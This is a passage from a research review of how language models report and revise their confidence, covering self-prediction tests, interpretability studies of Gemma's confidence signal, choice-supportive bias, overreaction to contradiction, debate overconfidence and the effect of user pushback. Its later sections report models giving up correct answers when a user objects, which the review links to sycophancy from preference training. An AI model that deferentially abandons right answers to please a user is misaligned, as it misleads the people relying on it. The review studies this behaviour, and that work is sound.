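Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku of 2024 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In a typical trial, the model saw a question but not the passage that contained the answer, and had to give a yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer without the passage. In another version, the model had already answered correctly with the passage and had to judge whether it would have done so without it. They then compared these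 judgements with how the models actually did without the passage.

Their central test compares models in pairs. Suppose one model says it can answer a question about a minor treaty and another says it can't. If these replies reflect the models' own abilities, the first model should do better than the second on such questions more often than it does worse. Moran and Whiting measure the match with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when the difference in confidence always agrees with the difference in performance and 0 when the two are unrelated. On average, τ was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Both values are slightly above chance but far too small to be useful.

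Even this small effect came from overall differences between the models. If one model is stronger overall and says yes more often, the pair will show some agreement between confidence and performance even if neither model can tell which questions suit it. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on five of the six sets. They also scrambled the question numbers separately for each model, which preserved the link between each model's confidence and its own performance but removed the difficulty that the two models had in common. On nearly every set, this raised τ well above its value in the unscrambled data. The models' confidence did predict their performance, but almost entirely because it tracked which questions were hard for both models.

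The sixth set, also of mathematics problems, had an average τ of 0.072, and there the effect survived among models of equal accuracy. It came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because their definition requires a model to assess its ability without first attempting the problem, but that distinction does not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the model.

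A second test compares a model's confidence with question difficulty. Moran and Whiting chose seven combinations of a model and a question set, asked the model about each question 20 times, and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. They then tried to predict the same model's errors from the average reply of all the models, each asked about itself. The group average predicted errors better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, its own replies had an AUROC of 0.62 and the group's had 0.75. For GPT-4o, also from 2024, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75.

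The shared sense of difficulty isn't very accurate either. On general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions really were for the models. Once Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. The models' explanations sometimes contained better information about their errors than their replies did. On three of the six sets, a simple statistical classifier predicted errors better than the model's own yes or no did. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as how often words like "maybe" and "wait" occurred.

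The two kinds of study measure different things, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with M-ratios of up to 0.90. Servajean and Servajean asked for confidence in an answer that the model had just given, while Moran and Whiting asked about an attempt that it had not made. A model can also get a higher M-ratio by recognising which questions are hard for models in general. A single yes or no hides differences in confidence, since a model that was 95% confident and one that was 60% confident would both answer yes. Finally, there was limited individual variation to detect, since a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions the models got right.

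The distinction matters when the adviser is another language model, because if both models' confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks to them, comparing the two numbers is a poor way to decide which one is right. Moran and Whiting showed this link with perceived difficulty only for predictions made without an answer. Comparing the models' confidence in completed answers may work better.

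### Where the confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated at what point a model evaluates its own answer. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in words such as "almost certain". The ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

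A large language model passes each token of the text through a stack of several dozen layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, which every layer updates, partly through a mechanism called attention. Attention draws information only from earlier tokens, so the activation at one token can't depend on anything later in the text.

The prompt in these experiments contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. At the line break, the model had processed its answer but not yet the request for a rating. If the activation there already represents the model's confidence, the model must have computed it unprompted and stored it for later use. If confidence first appears at the final colon, the model computes it on request. Kumaran and colleagues used five kinds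 of intervention to test which happens.

The first experiment used steering. The researchers subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones to get a direction that represents confidence. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, so the result wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model near its answer.

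Kumaran and colleagues next used patching to test whether the activation at one position is enough to restore confidence. They overwrote the tokens of confident answers with averages from other questions. The model could no longer assess the answer, and its confidence rating fell to the lowest category. They then put back the original activation at one position in one layer. Doing this at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, and doing it at the final colon recovered nearly all of it. The colon result is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from that position.

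Ablation tests whether the model normally needs the information held at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation there with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, but the same replacement one token later had no effect.

Swapping activations between questions rules out another explanation for these results, that the line break stores the content of the answer and the model works out its confidence from that content later. When the researchers inserted the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions of similar confidence caused some disruption, as any foreign activation would, but no comparable shift up or down.

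The last intervention blocked attention between tokens to find how confidence reaches the final colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did, so the model was not working out its confidence afresh at the colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, and blocking the line break's attention to the answer, in earlier layers, changed about 20%. Confidence therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

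The evidence is weakest for the link from line break to colon. Blocking that link had an effect only with a shortened prompt, possibly because the original prompt had a hundred or more tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, which offered other routes. Even with the short prompt, about four in five ratings did not change. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the main route, but not the only one. They found the same general pattern with other question sets, in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect because the reasoning text also held information about confidence.

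### First-order and second-order confidence

These experiments bear on a distinction neuroscientists draw between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the signal that selects the answer also determines the confidence, so doubt is a weak preference for the chosen answer. In a second-order account, a separate evaluation follows the choice and relies partly on information that wasn't used to make it. Only a second-order system can choose an answer and then detect that it is probably wrong.

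In a language model, the first-order signal would be the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on these probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. (Another passage of the paper gives about 75%, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.) Intervening at the token just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first word, did not change the stated confidence. Both results favour a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

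A model's separate evaluation of its answer isn't necessarily a better guide to correctness than the answer's token probabilities. In the same experiments, average token probability predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly above the 0.71 for stated confidence.

### Correctness or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that a model's reported confidence also reflects whether it will commit to its answer. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later, separate step, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to withhold it and say "I don't know". The prompt for the rating didn't mention this later choice. Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted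 whether the model committed to it.

In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of confidence stated in verbal categories was only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness and was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for commitment. Token-probability confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and it predicted commitment about as well as correctness.

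Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it could predict whether a model gives an answer better than it predicts whether that answer is correct, so this difference alone proves little. Suppose the model withheld every answer it rated below 60%. The rating would predict that choice perfectly because it determines the choice, but it would predict correctness only imperfectly, since it doesn't determine which answers are correct.

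Kumaran therefore removed from each kind of confidence the part that the other could account for, and checked what the remainder predicted. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, its remainder should predict neither outcome. These are the median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and question set:

| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting commitment |
|---|---|---|
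| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

After accounting for token probabilities, what remained of stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was right, but still predicted whether the model would stand by it. In some combinations, higher remaining confidence even went with lower accuracy. The conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the information about correctness in the ratings, which is plausible for these models because the ratings added almost nothing when Kumaran predicted correctness from both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier paper by Kumaran and other colleagues, found that each kind of confidence helps predict whether a model withholds an answer, even after accounting for the other.

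The pattern was similar in four reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. Token probabilities are a less useful comparison for these models, because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of the answer token is close to 1 and provides little information. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran had both. Stated confidence may be the best available measure of correctness for reasoning models, even though it is flawed.

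Kumaran also examined the activation just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, before the model had received any instruction about committing to the answer or withholding it. From this activation, a simple classifier could predict the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Some of this difference is expected, because a model's internal state helps cause its next decision, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The direction in the activation that predicted commitment was also almost exactly at right angles to the one that predicted correctness, which is harder to explain. If the model committed to answers because it judged them correct, the two directions should show some overlap.

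Kumaran found causal evidence by steering Gemma 4. Pushing the model towards low confidence, along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities, made it withhold more answers. This result comes from one model because the directions for stated confidence and token probabilities were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

Results from the same classifiers may explain Moran and Whiting's results. At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had answered, the AUROC for correctness was just 0.53, close to chance. If other models are similar, a model asked to predict its success before answering has very little information about it.

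### What this means for studies that use stated confidence

Suppose a model says it is 80% sure the railway bridge opened in 1932, and only 50% sure after a user objects. On Kumaran's account, the model may have become less ready to stand by the date without thinking it any less likely to be right. Bayes' rule only specifies how far an estimate of correctness should move. Comparing stated confidence with an ideal observer is therefore sound only to the extent that stated confidence reflects the model's estimate of being right. Otherwise, a model could look irrational because the researcher measured the wrong quantity.

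Researchers can reduce this problem. With models that don't reason step by step, they can check whether token probabilities move in the same way as the ratings. With any model, they can vary the adviser's accuracy. An objection from an adviser who is no better than chance shouldn't change an estimate of correctness, so a large drop in stated confidence would suggest that the rating reflects something other than evidence. Stated confidence might even be the better measure for some purposes, such as predicting whether a model will abandon its answer, where the model's commitment to the answer matters more than whether the answer is correct.

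The two papers on Gemma have compatible findings but less compatible interpretations. Both conclude that the source of stated confidence is just after the answer and that it isn't a simple readout of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer's quality. Their interventions show that the signal exists and influences the rating, but not that the part beyond token probabilities is related to quality. In the later paper, that part was almost useless for predicting correctness. The question sets and formats differed, so the earlier description could still hold for open trivia questions. Still, the combined results better support a stored evaluation that mixes some evidence about the answer with a good deal of readiness to commit to it.

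### How inflated confidence gets into the number

Neither paper explains why stated confidence is so often too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components responsible in two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, changing only the model's answer to the correct one. They then measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones in each version.

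The researchers concentrated on cases where the model's leaning towards high ratings dropped sharply when the correct answer replaced its own, meaning that it was more confident in its mistake than in the truth. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference. In both models, the components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers and acted at the last token before the rating. In Qwen2.5-3B, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high ratings across the two models. The components were largely the same for different question sets, which suggests that the mechanism for inflating confidence is a general one.

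Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components towards lower confidence while the models rated their answers. On questions about entities of varying fame, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B at the best setting, from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.65 to 0.07 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

These are large improvements in calibration, but calibration can improve without any improvement in sensitivity. The constant model in the first section, for example, has a perfect ECE but uninformative ratings. When Llama's steering strength was raised from a moderate level to the next one up, its ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020 but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the ratings had probably become more alike and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. A conversion table based on past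 questions could lower the ECE without this loss.

These components are in the later layers, where Kumaran and colleagues also found confidence at the final colon, just before the model stated it. The stored evaluation may itself be inflated, or the inflation may enter when the model turns it into a number. Zhao and colleagues intervened only at the last token, so their results fit either possibility. If the inflation enters at the end, the stored evaluation may be better calibrated than the number the user sees, and reading it directly would be a better remedy than steering the output.

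## How does a model's confidence move when another adviser contradicts it?

When an adviser contradicts a language model, the model's confidence in its first answer usually falls further than the evidence justifies. Showing the model its first answer raises its confidence in that answer, even though this adds no new evidence. Both effects occur in ordinary conversations, where earlier answers stay in the context, and which one is stronger varies between models. In debates, however, models assigned to defend one side become more confident as the opposition continues.

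### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both effects against the ideal observer described earlier. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint; the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Most of the results are for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

In the first turn, Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers created the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the right latitude, which made the task hard enough that Gemma got about 75% of the questions right. The reply had to begin "My answer is:", so the researchers could read Gemma's confidence from the token probabilities of "a" and "b". These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the underlying scores by 3.3, the value that worked best on 40,000 separate questions. This lowered the ECE to 0.09. The AUROC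 was 0.88, so Gemma's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well.

In the second turn, the prompt gave Gemma another language model's answer and that model's accuracy on these questions, such as 70%. It then said Gemma could change its own answer. The researchers invented this adviser. They set its accuracy between 50%, which the prompt described as random chance, and 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and made it oppose Gemma's answer, support it or give no answer.

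The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer. A language model can access an earlier turn only through the text in its context, so they could record Gemma's confidence, hide its answer by replacing it with "xx", and ask for a final choice. This experiment is not possible with people, because they remember their answers. The three kinds of advice, six accuracy levels, and two displays (first answer shown or hidden) made 36 versions of the second turn, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

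Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the option Gemma chose first, even if it later switched. If Gemma's confidence in option b began at 0.80 and ended at 0.20, they recorded a fall of 0.60, although Gemma was then 0.80 confident in option a.

### Confidence from seeing its own answer

Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Most of these changes followed opposing advice, after which Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but it gave a different answer about 12% of the time when its first was hidden (calculated from the averages). Those changes came from randomness in the model's word choice and small differences between the two prompts.

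Gemma's confidence shifted in the same way. The table shows the average difference between each model's final confidence and the ideal observer's, for the three models the researchers compared with it. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
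| Supporting | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Supporting | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

With no advice, the ideal observer's confidence does not change. Gemma 3 12B matched the ideal observer almost exactly when its first answer was hidden, so being asked again did not by itself distort its confidence. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high. This is choice-supportive bias, which means being more confident in an answer because one has already given it. It is an error because Gemma based its first answer on knowledge it still has in the second turn, so the answer is not additional evidence.

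### What the bias is not

Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations for Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer. The simplest is that Gemma copies the earlier answer without processing the question again. They used a task that Gemma always gets right, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so it must have processed the question again. The result doesn't rule out some copying on harder questions. Gemma kept about a quarter of the wrong answers even on this trivial task, and it has much less reason to overrule a displayed latitude when it only partly knows the correct one.

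A second possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything Gemma needed was in the context. Gemma's accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as before. It changed its answer 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. The bias therefore doesn't depend on context outweighing knowledge from training. It is unclear whether the bias was weaker than in the original experiment, because the main text reports no significant difference but a figure caption reports a significantly smaller bias.

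Gemma's bias towards keeping a visible first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, as similar biases in people may. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so authorship wasn't the only thing that changed. The result makes Gemma's behaviour look stranger, because another model's answer provides some evidence that Gemma's own earlier answer doesn't, yet Gemma apparently gave extra weight only to its own.

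Models also show this bias in other tasks. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted psychological tests of memory and evaluation for 19 models. They found that models may remember or rate options in ways that favour their earlier choices.

### How much too far opposing advice moves it

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was 0.30 lower than the ideal observer's. Kumaran and colleagues also divided each actual change in confidence by the ideal change. The average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice, so Gemma overreacted strongly to contradiction and only slightly to agreement. In the earlier example, the model is 0.80 confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. With Gemma's average ratios, that model's confidence would drop to 0.37 instead of 0.63 after opposing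 advice, and rise to 0.91 instead of 0.90 after supporting advice.

The 2.58 is a rough average that would change with the range of adviser accuracies tested, because the ratio depends heavily on accuracy. An adviser with 50% accuracy should cause no change in confidence, so the ratio is undefined. Opposing advice from an adviser with 100% accuracy should reduce confidence to zero, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. The ratio can be large only between these extremes, and it grows when the model starts out very confident, because the ideal drop is then small.

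A clearer measure is the confidence Gemma needed to resist opposing advice half the time. For an ideal observer, this threshold equals the adviser's accuracy. The researchers estimated Gemma's thresholds from 10,000 questions per condition, with the first answer hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
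| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, Gemma was told that the adviser was no better than chance, yet it changed its answer half the time even when it was 0.77 confident, as if the adviser were right 77% of the time. This threshold rose from row to row, so Gemma did take account of stated accuracy. But it gave some weight to uninformative contradictions and far too much to slightly informative ones.

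Above the threshold, Gemma abruptly stopped switching. An S-shaped curve with a steep drop fitted the relationship between confidence and switching much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.96 versus 0.69). Without advice, the relationship was close to a straight line. A small difference in initial confidence can therefore determine whether a contradiction changes the model's answer. This may be one reason the same model keeps its answer on some questions but not others when it is contradicted.

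The size of Gemma's confidence changes also did not follow the ideal pattern. When an 80% accurate adviser disagrees, the ideal drop is 0.30 at a starting confidence of 0.50, peaks at 0.33 when starting confidence is about 0.67, and shrinks to 0.03 at 0.99. Multiplying these ideal changes by a constant would not reproduce Gemma's behaviour.

### Two errors that can cancel

When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer and received opposing advice, its average confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure was 0.01. These gaps were small because the confidence boost from seeing the answer offset an excessive response to the advice. After subtracting the boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice 2.0 times its proper weight. Testing only this condition, the closest to an ordinary chat, could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the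 models weigh disagreement almost perfectly.

This balance depends on the model. GPT-4o got a smaller boost from seeing its own answer and remained 0.25 underconfident after opposing advice. It switched answers 83.8% of the time even when it could see its original one, compared with 39.2% for Gemma 3 12B. The balance can also change between conversations, because an application that summarises old messages or starts a new session may remove the model's answer but keep the objection. Both Gemma models would then go from roughly the right average confidence to severe underconfidence.

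### How much of this is loss of confidence?

The token probabilities are also harder to interpret in the second turn. In the first turn, they show how strongly the model favours each option as the answer to the question. Once the model has read the adviser's answer and an invitation to change, they can also reflect a tendency to go along with the adviser. A model that has learned to agree with the last speaker would give the adviser's option a high probability even if some internal estimate of correctness had hardly changed.

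The result from the 50% adviser fits this possibility, because random advice shouldn't change an estimate of correctness. Kumaran's later finding that token probabilities track correctness better than stated confidence doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since he measured them before the model had any advice to defer to. One could test this by showing the model the advice, asking separately whether its first answer is true, and comparing the probability of "true" with the probability of keeping the answer. If the two differ, some of the apparent underconfidence is a failure of control, meaning the model gives up an answer it still rates as likely to be right.

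The invitation to change the answer can't explain the whole effect. It also appeared in the prompts with supporting advice or no advice, and there Gemma 3 12B rarely or never switched when it could see its answer. The invitation may still have amplified the effect of opposing advice, since mentioning a change right after reporting a disagreement could suggest that a change is expected. The adviser's shared training data should have reduced the effect, because it was a reason to move less than the ideal observer.

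Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. But they doubt that this sycophancy is the whole explanation, because they would expect it to exaggerate the effect of supporting advice too.

### Other models and other questions

Gemma 3 27B gave opposing advice 3.40 times its ideal weight and supporting advice 1.26 times. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 2.44 and 1.08. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did not provide token probabilities, but it too switched answers less often when it could see its original answer (18.1% of the time) than when it could not (42.6%). A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model switched more often after supporting advice than after opposing advice, so the researchers concluded that it could not follow advice and did not analyse it further.

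GPT-4o's figures need more caution than Gemma 3 12B's. When GPT-4o's first answer was hidden and it received no advice, it still changed 35.2% of its answers, and its final confidence in its first choice was 0.15 too low. Up to about half of its underconfidence after opposing advice may therefore come from answering the question again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found similar instability in five GPT-4o agents that answered difficult multiple-choice questions and then saw one another's answers. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, 37% of their 5,200 answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone, so an experiment without this control would attribute too many changes to disagreement.

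To test whether the two biases extend beyond questions about latitude, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B four-option factual questions, of which it answered 40.5% correctly. They then fitted a regression that predicted Gemma's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer. The regression performed best when opposing and supporting advice could have different weights. Trained only on the factual questions, it also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and answer changes on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

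The biases also appear in mathematics, which suggests that they are not limited to recalling facts. We learn less about how models defend their reasoning, because the earlier turn in this design contains only the chosen option and the adviser gives no argument. A model that could see its own correct working would have a good reason to discount an unexplained objection. The design also differs from real use, where advisers seldom come with a stated accuracy and questions often have no fixed list of options.

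The exact ratios also should not be applied to current systems, because GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and the Gemma 3 models from early 2025. Not all models err in the same direction, either. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) compared how three small models responded to suggested answers. SmolLM3-3B accepted suggestions whether they were right or wrong, GPT-4o-mini tended to resist even correct ones, and Qwen3-4B came closer to accepting only those that would improve its answer.

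### Confidence that rises in debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, found that opposition was followed by higher confidence. They arranged debates between ten models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy motions. The researchers assigned each model a side. Both models wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one they privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. These are the average bets, in percent, from 60 debates in each condition:

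| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Each model placed its opening bet before it saw anything from its opponent, so the 72.9% reflects initial overconfidence, and the later rise is the response to opposition. In the last condition, the models started at exactly the right average, but their bets still rose by 7 points even though the prompt had given them the answer. Two models began that condition well below 50%, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%. If both had returned to 50%, the average would have risen by only 2 points, so other bets must have risen too.

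In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets of at least 75%. This could occasionally happen between two well-calibrated debaters, although Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible. Each model placed its closing bet after writing its own last speech and before seeing its opponent's, so both might have reason to think they were ahead. The average bet of 83.3% is better evidence of overconfidence. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters' bets must average 50% across both sides, whatever each of them has seen.

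The bets can't show which models were overconfident in a given debate, because there was no reliable verdict. A jury of AI judges agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of the debates and gave about 70% of the wins to the side opposing the motion.

The adviser in the two-turn experiment could have agreed with the model, so its disagreement was informative. A debate opponent predictably argues against the model whatever the truth is, so the mere fact of opposition should not change the model's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen's expectation that opposing arguments would lower confidence is therefore not quite right. A calibrated debater would gain confidence when the opposing speech was weaker than expected and lose it when the speech was stronger, with no change on average. For a debater that began at 72.9%, good evidence about the debate should have lowered average confidence towards 50%. The rise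 in confidence is therefore still an error, but a different one from giving too little weight to an adviser's disagreement.

### Neutral follow-up questions

If rereading its own words makes a model more confident, a long conversation might raise its confidence even when nobody disagrees. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then received four neutral follow-up requests, such as to elaborate or explain its reasoning step by step. Harshavardhan predicted that stated confidence would rise over the five turns.

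Confidence did not rise reliably in any of the models when another adviser contradicted them. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, while Gemini's rose by 0.1 and GPT-5.2's by 0.7. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. On factual questions, no model's confidence changed, but it was already between about 98% and 100%, which left little room for an increase.

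The study is too small to show much about how these models differ. It had 15 questions per model in the follow-up condition, only five of them open-ended. The method is also unclear. The confidence figures reportedly come from a follow-up question asked only once per conversation, yet the paper compares confidence at the first and fifth turns.

Harshavardhan also reports that calibration would improve naturally if conversation didn't disrupt it. When Gemini answered the same questions repeatedly in fresh sessions, its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first repetition. But a model can't learn from earlier sessions that aren't in its context, and Gemini's confidence hardly changed. The scoring of its answers must have changed instead, probably for the open-ended questions, which had no single correct answer. GPT-5.2's ECE over the five turns was 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629, which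 looks more like noise than drift. These results are therefore not good evidence that conversation affects calibration.

The lack of an increase in Harshavardhan's study doesn't contradict the choice-supportive bias in Gemma 3 12B, because the two studies used different methods. Kumaran and colleagues chose questions that Gemma found moderately difficult, measured confidence from token probabilities and asked the model to choose again. Harshavardhan used stated confidence and asked for elaboration, which can lead a model to qualify its answer as easily as to support it. A fair test for the bias in current models would repeat the hidden and visible conditions with questions that those models often get wrong.

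### Why would an adviser lower confidence and an opponent raise it?

The most important difference is probably that a debater can't change sides. Gemma could adopt the adviser's answer, and its prompt included a reminder of this option. Prasad and Nguyen's models had to defend the side they were given, and their instructions for the speeches included sections on "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". The models had to bet on whether they were winning just after writing several paragraphs arguing that they were.

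*CRAwDAD*, a 2025 study, supports this explanation because its debaters were free to concede. Two models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. They were more likely to change their answers when the opponent was more confident, so debate alone does not stop models from conceding. After switching, models were often more confident in the opponent's answer than they had been in their own. However, the prompt told them to be confident, and their confidence never fell below 60%.

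That last result also shows how two measures of the same change can seem to contradict each other. If a model goes from 0.80 confidence in its own answer to 0.90 confidence in its opponent's, its confidence in its final answer has risen by 0.10, but by Kumaran and colleagues' measure, which follows the first answer, its confidence has fallen by 0.70. Adopting another answer doesn't always raise confidence, though. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) exposed four models to groups of peers and found that average confidence fell more when the peers were unanimous than when they were divided, even though unanimous groups changed more answers.

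The model's own words may also affect its confidence more in debates. In the two-turn experiment, seeing a single letter from its earlier turn raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.2. By the end of a debate, a model's context contains three of its own speeches and only two of its opponent's. If choice-supportive bias grows with the amount of supporting text, it could outweigh the effect of contradiction. This is a conjecture, and Harshavardhan's results don't support it, because neutral elaboration also adds the model's own text but doesn't reliably raise its confidence. But text written to win an argument may have a stronger effect than text written to explain an answer.

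The two experiments also measured different judgements. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities to measure confidence that an answer is correct. Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to state their chance of winning, which depends on persuading a judge. Kumaran's later work suggests that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, which a debater's role requires. This could explain why the bets start high and perhaps why they rise with each speech.

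The framing of the debate prompt affects how much models raise their bets. When Prasad and Nguyen told models that their opponent, actually an identical copy, was a highly skilled debater, the models' bets rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. When they asked models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, bets rose by only about 3 points. The models still had to defend an assigned side in both cases, so that requirement alone can't explain the full increase.

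None of these experiments completely separates the explanations. To separate them, researchers could use questions with known answers and either let a model choose a side or assign it one, then show it the same objection from an adviser or from an opponent who has to disagree. They would also need to hide the model's earlier text in half of the trials and record both token probabilities and stated confidence. The debaters' role would be the main cause if confidence rose only on assigned sides, and choice-supportive bias would be if confidence rose whenever the model could see its earlier arguments, whether its side was chosen or assigned.

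## Does disagreement from the user make a model's calibration worse?

Disagreement from the user made calibration worse in small models from 2024. After a user pushed back, these models gave up many right answers and were overconfident in the answers they gave next. There is much less evidence that their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have tested whether current models change their answers when a user disagrees, but a short search of recent papers found no test of whether their calibration changes too.

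Post-training rewards models for replies that people like, so a user's objection may influence a model in a way that the anonymous adviser in the two-turn experiment did not.

### What an objection can change

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right. A user then replies "I think you're wrong" to every answer, and the model switches 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Because each question has only two options, switching a wrong answer makes it right, so the model now has 70 − 30 + 10 = 50 right answers.

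The model changed 40% of its answers, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the objections did any harm. If it had abandoned 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, it would also have changed 40%, but its accuracy would have risen to 90%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticise the usual flip rate because it doesn't distinguish corrections from capitulations.

The model's confidence could respond to the objections in several ways:

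| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objections | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
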